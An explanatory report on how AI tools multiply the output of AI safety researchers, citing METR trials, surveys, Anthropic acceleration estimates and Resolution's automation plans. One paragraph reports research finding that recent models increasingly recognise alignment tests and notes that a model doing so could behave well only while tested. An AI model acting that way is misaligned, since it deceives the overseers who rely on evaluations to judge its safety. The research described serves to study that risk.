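Effective labour is the number of researchers, N, multiplied by their average output, a, measured relative to what they would produce without AI tools. If the field has 25% more people after a year and each produces 50% more, effective labour rises by 87.5% (1.25 × 1.5 = 1.875). At that rate it would double every 13 months, while headcount would take just over three years to double. The pattern of headcount growth would also matter less. Even if the field added only a constant number of people each year, effective labour would grow by more than 50% a year for as long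 as AI tools kept raising each researcher's output by 50% a year.

A 50% rise in output is close to what people in technical jobs report. METR (2026) surveyed 349 of them between February and April, including 71 researchers and 129 academics and PhD students. The median respondent thought that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, a rise of 54% in a year. The median respondent expected it to be 2.5 times as valuable by March 2027, a rise of only 25%. However, people are bad at judging how much AI helps them, and controlled trials have given lower figures.

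### Trials with and without AI

In early 2025, METR asked 16 experienced open-source developers to list tasks they planned to do on their own projects, then chose at random which ones they could use AI for. Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%).

METR (2026) repeated the experiment from August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and over 800 tasks. For the 10 developers who had taken part before, AI cut the time per task by 18%, which means 22% more tasks per hour. For the 47 new developers it cut the time by 4%. Both confidence intervals include a 9% increase in time, so neither result rules out a small slowdown.

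METR thinks these figures are probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those who did take part said they had held back tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Developers who ran several AI agents at once had trouble reporting how long each task took. These problems will get worse as the tools improve, because fewer people will agree to work without them.

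A newer design avoids the problem by giving everyone AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a model-training script. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match the eight-hour results with Opus 4.6, a speed-up of 1.8 times. That is a large difference between two models, but the pilot didn't measure the gain over working without AI, because every participant had it. The task also has an obvious measure of success, which many research tasks lack.

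### What researchers say about their own output

Respondents to METR's survey said AI made them three times as fast, but estimated that it made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how METR phrased the question. The difference matters because people use AI for tasks they wouldn't otherwise have bothered with. For example, a researcher might build an interactive dashboard in a fraction of the usual time, even though the project hardly needs one.

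METR's own staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group in the survey. Their answers are especially relevant here because they are safety researchers, but they also know about METR's earlier finding that developers overestimated AI's effect on their task times by about 40 percentage points. METR tentatively thinks this knowledge made their answers more accurate. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures. METR could check the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

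Anthropic's staff have reported higher gains. In a staff survey on Claude Opus 4.5, cited by LessWrong forum user wunan, heavy users reported a median gain of 2 times and a mean of over 3 times, but fewer than 20 people answered. Cotra (2026) wrote in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that by November 2026, staff were informally reporting gains of about 12 times from internal models. METR reviewed one of Anthropic's risk reports in May 2026 and considered the staff survey behind it weak evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR also suspects that Anthropic's staff count time saved on tasks they would never have done without AI.

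Another approach uses records of people's work with AI to estimate how much time it saved them. METR (2026) did this for seven of its technical staff and found that AI made them 1.5 to 13 times as fast on the tasks they used it for. The researcher who did the analysis treats this as a soft upper limit and thinks the true productivity gain is much lower.

All of these measurements come from METR:

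| Evidence | People | Comparison | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trial, early 2025 | 16 developers | Task time with and without AI | 19% longer with AI |
| Trial, late 2025 | 10 returning developers | Task time with and without AI | 18% shorter with AI |
| Trial, late 2025 | 47 new developers | Task time with and without AI | 4% shorter with AI |
| Work records, January 2026 | 7 METR staff | Estimated time saved on tasks done with AI | 1.5 to 13 times as fast |
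| Survey, early 2026 | 349 technical workers | Own estimate against having no AI | 1.4 to 2 times the value, 3 times the speed |
| Pilot, November 2026 | Users of Fable 5 and Opus 4.6 | Newer model against older model | 1.8 times as fast |

A reasonable guess for a, the factor by which AI tools multiply a researcher's output, is between 1.2 (from the returning developers) and 2 (from the survey) in early 2026. Newer models have probably raised it since. At those values, the 604 technical FTEs on McAleese's list produce as much as about 725 to 1,200 people would without AI. Growing from the lower figure to the higher one would take more than two years of hiring at 25% a year, so the effect of AI tools is now more uncertain than the field's recent growth rate.

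### Faster coding and faster research

Anthropic has reported that its staff merge eight times as much code per day as they did before AI. In July 2026, METR estimated how much this might raise research output. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and more code can partly make up for less of other kinds of work, then Cobb-Douglas, a standard economic formula, implies that output rises by a factor of 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8. Every model METR tried gave a factor above 2, assuming the new code was as good and as concise as the old.

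The gain is smaller if each project needs a fixed amount of other work. If coding takes five days of a ten-day project and becomes eight times as fast, the project takes 5.6 days, and the researcher finishes 1.8 times as many projects. If checking the AI's code adds a day, the researcher finishes 1.5 times as many. The amount of code the researcher writes rises by the same factor as the number of projects. Anthropic's eightfold rise in code therefore suggests that its staff have moved towards work that involves much more code, or that some of the code is longer or less useful than before.

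In March 2026, METR found that software maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written changes that had passed a benchmark's automatic tests. People therefore still need to review AI-written work, and mistakes can be harder to notice in safety research than in software. For example, an error in an experiment might make a dangerous model look safe.

AI is also weaker at the parts of research that depend on judgement. In METR's latest tests, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), one such task was to design new evaluations of AI systems, which is a large part of METR's own work. METR's staff didn't consider any of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring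 philosophical arguments.

Epoch AI tested six current models on real tasks from its own work. Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. These tasks are closer to a safety organisation's everyday work than coding benchmarks are, but a model that falls short of the standard can still save staff a lot of time.

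AI agents can already do parts of a safety study when people choose the question. In work that METR published in November 2026, three researchers had agents explore 55 tests, 19 of alignment and 36 of capabilities. The researchers found that recent models are getting better at telling the two kinds apart, often because the setting of a test looks fake. The result is important because a model that recognises an alignment test could behave well only during testing. The agents let three people examine all 55 tests, but the researchers still had to think of the question and see why the answer mattered.

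### How tools could compound

Output per researcher could keep accelerating if better tools help people build the next generation of tools faster. Suppose that each generation doubles the speed at which researchers work, and that the first takes 12 months to build. What happens next depends on how much harder each generation is to build than the one before:

| Work needed for each new generation | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
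| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same as the last | 12 months | 6 months | 3 months | 1.5 months |
| Twice the last | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Three times the last | 12 months | 18 months | 27 months | 40.5 months |

In the top row, progress explodes within two years. In the middle row, the tools improve at a steady exponential rate, and in the bottom row they improve more and more slowly. Tools help to build tools in all three cases, so evidence that they do doesn't by itself show that growth will speed up.

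The best evidence that AI tools are speeding up research comes from Anthropic. METR's staff spent 11 weeks there, held about 15 interviews, and reviewed internal data for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR estimated a 1.9-fold acceleration on Anthropic's main index of benchmark scores (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), but only 1.4-fold when it included other companies' models. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. Outsiders can't check that guess because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

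Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, argues that researchers must have sped up far more than twofold. Progress also comes from more computing power for training, so doubling its overall pace through better algorithms alone means finding improvements about 2 to 3 times as fast. Finding them also takes experiments, and if labour and computing for experiments matter equally, labour has to increase by the square of that speedup, or 4 to 9 times. The easiest improvements are found first, so sustaining the pace takes even more labour, and Cotra estimates an increase of roughly 10 times. This is close to the 12 times that Anthropic's staff report, but both numbers are very uncertain.

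The calculation assumes that computing for experiments hasn't also sped up. Tadepalli points out in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026) that a company with faster researchers has a strong reason to give them more computing power. Allowing for this cuts AI's share of the acceleration to below half. METR had access to evidence that Tadepalli didn't, but its 80% figure is a guess, and Tadepalli's argument about incentives is good.

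Tadepalli uses a formula in which progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing^0.45. If AI tools double a safety team's effective labour but its computing budget stays the same, the team makes progress 2^0.55 ≈ 1.46 times as fast. With ten times the labour, it makes progress about 3.5 times as fast. The exponents are for improving AI models, and a theorist who rarely runs experiments would lose much less from a fixed computing budget. For empirical safety research, though, funders would have to pay for more experiments to get the full benefit of faster researchers.

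Human review and unclear measures of success also limit compounding. An AI system can try thousands of ways to make a script run faster because it can time each one to see which worked. Nobody has an equally good way to score a new idea about alignment, so a person has to read it, and generating ideas faster mostly increases the number waiting for review.

People who study AI research disagree about how much these limits will matter. *When AI Builds AI*, a report by Toner, Beers and colleagues on a CSET workshop, describes some observers who expect fully automated AI research that accelerates rapidly and others who see AI as one more step in the long history of software tools. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration at Anthropic over the next year.

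The formula E = N × a would also stop holding under full automation, because AI systems could then add research without any people. Full automation hasn't happened yet. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development.

### Resolution's bet on automation

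Resolution, the AI safety nonprofit with the $160 million grant, plans to spend heavily on AI systems that prove theorems and run experiments. Its founders thought in mid-2026 that AI had recently become capable of this work, because coding agents had improved rapidly since late 2025 and AI models had begun to produce new mathematics, such as a disproof of a conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points.

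The plan responds to the problem of unclear measures by combining theory with experiments, which gives Resolution two ways to catch false progress. If an AI system proposes a training method, researchers can check whether it works on real models and whether there is a mathematical reason to expect it to keep working. Computers can check formal proofs, which could reduce human review. But the proofs will be about simplified models of AI systems, so people will still have to judge whether the simplifications leave out something dangerous.

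Resolution expects to start with fairly ordinary methods, such as having one company's model check another's work. It also wants to record how experienced researchers choose problems, so that models can learn from them. Its founders say they aren't confident that automation will work in time, even if the AI systems aren't trying to deceive anyone, because some research mistakes are very hard to catch.

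If the bet succeeds, Resolution's headcount will be a poor measure of how much research it does. Hiring managers expect demand for junior researchers to fall. Success could speed up that fall, leaving fewer people learning to make the judgements that automated research still requires.

### Whether safety gains on capabilities

The tools that speed up safety research also speed up the work of making AI more capable, and may help it more. Capabilities researchers can often measure success with a benchmark score or a training time, and current AI is best at tasks with such clear measures. If tools double the output of each capabilities researcher but raise that of each safety researcher by only 50%, safety's output relative to capabilities falls by a quarter. The safety field would need a third more people to restore the earlier ratio.

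Faster AI progress also leaves less time for safety research. If dangerous systems were two years away instead of four, a field of 100 people growing by 25% a year would do 225 person-years of work before they arrived, instead of 577. Each researcher would have to be about 2.6 times as productive to get the same amount done. Doubling their output wouldn't be enough, because the field would have been largest in the two lost years.

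Safety funders can arguably buy AI labour much faster than they can train people. A newcomer may need a fellowship and several years of experience before they can lead a project, whereas an organisation can double its use of AI as soon as it has the money. Coefficient Giving already encourages its grantees to ask for larger computing budgets. Safety organisations also spend much less on AI than the AI companies do, so they can increase that spending several times over without needing an unusual amount of money by the industry's standards.

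This reply is strongest for work that a computer can check or that one researcher can review quickly, such as searching a model for ways around its safeguards. It is weaker where the field is short of people who can choose the right question, since funders can't yet buy that skill from an AI company. Outsiders may also have to work with weaker tools. Anthropic's staff report gains of about 12 times from using internal models, and Resolution predicts that AI companies will keep some of their best models from wide release for long periods. It adds that companies may share these models only with organisations that have invested heavily in security, which many small safety groups can't afford to do.
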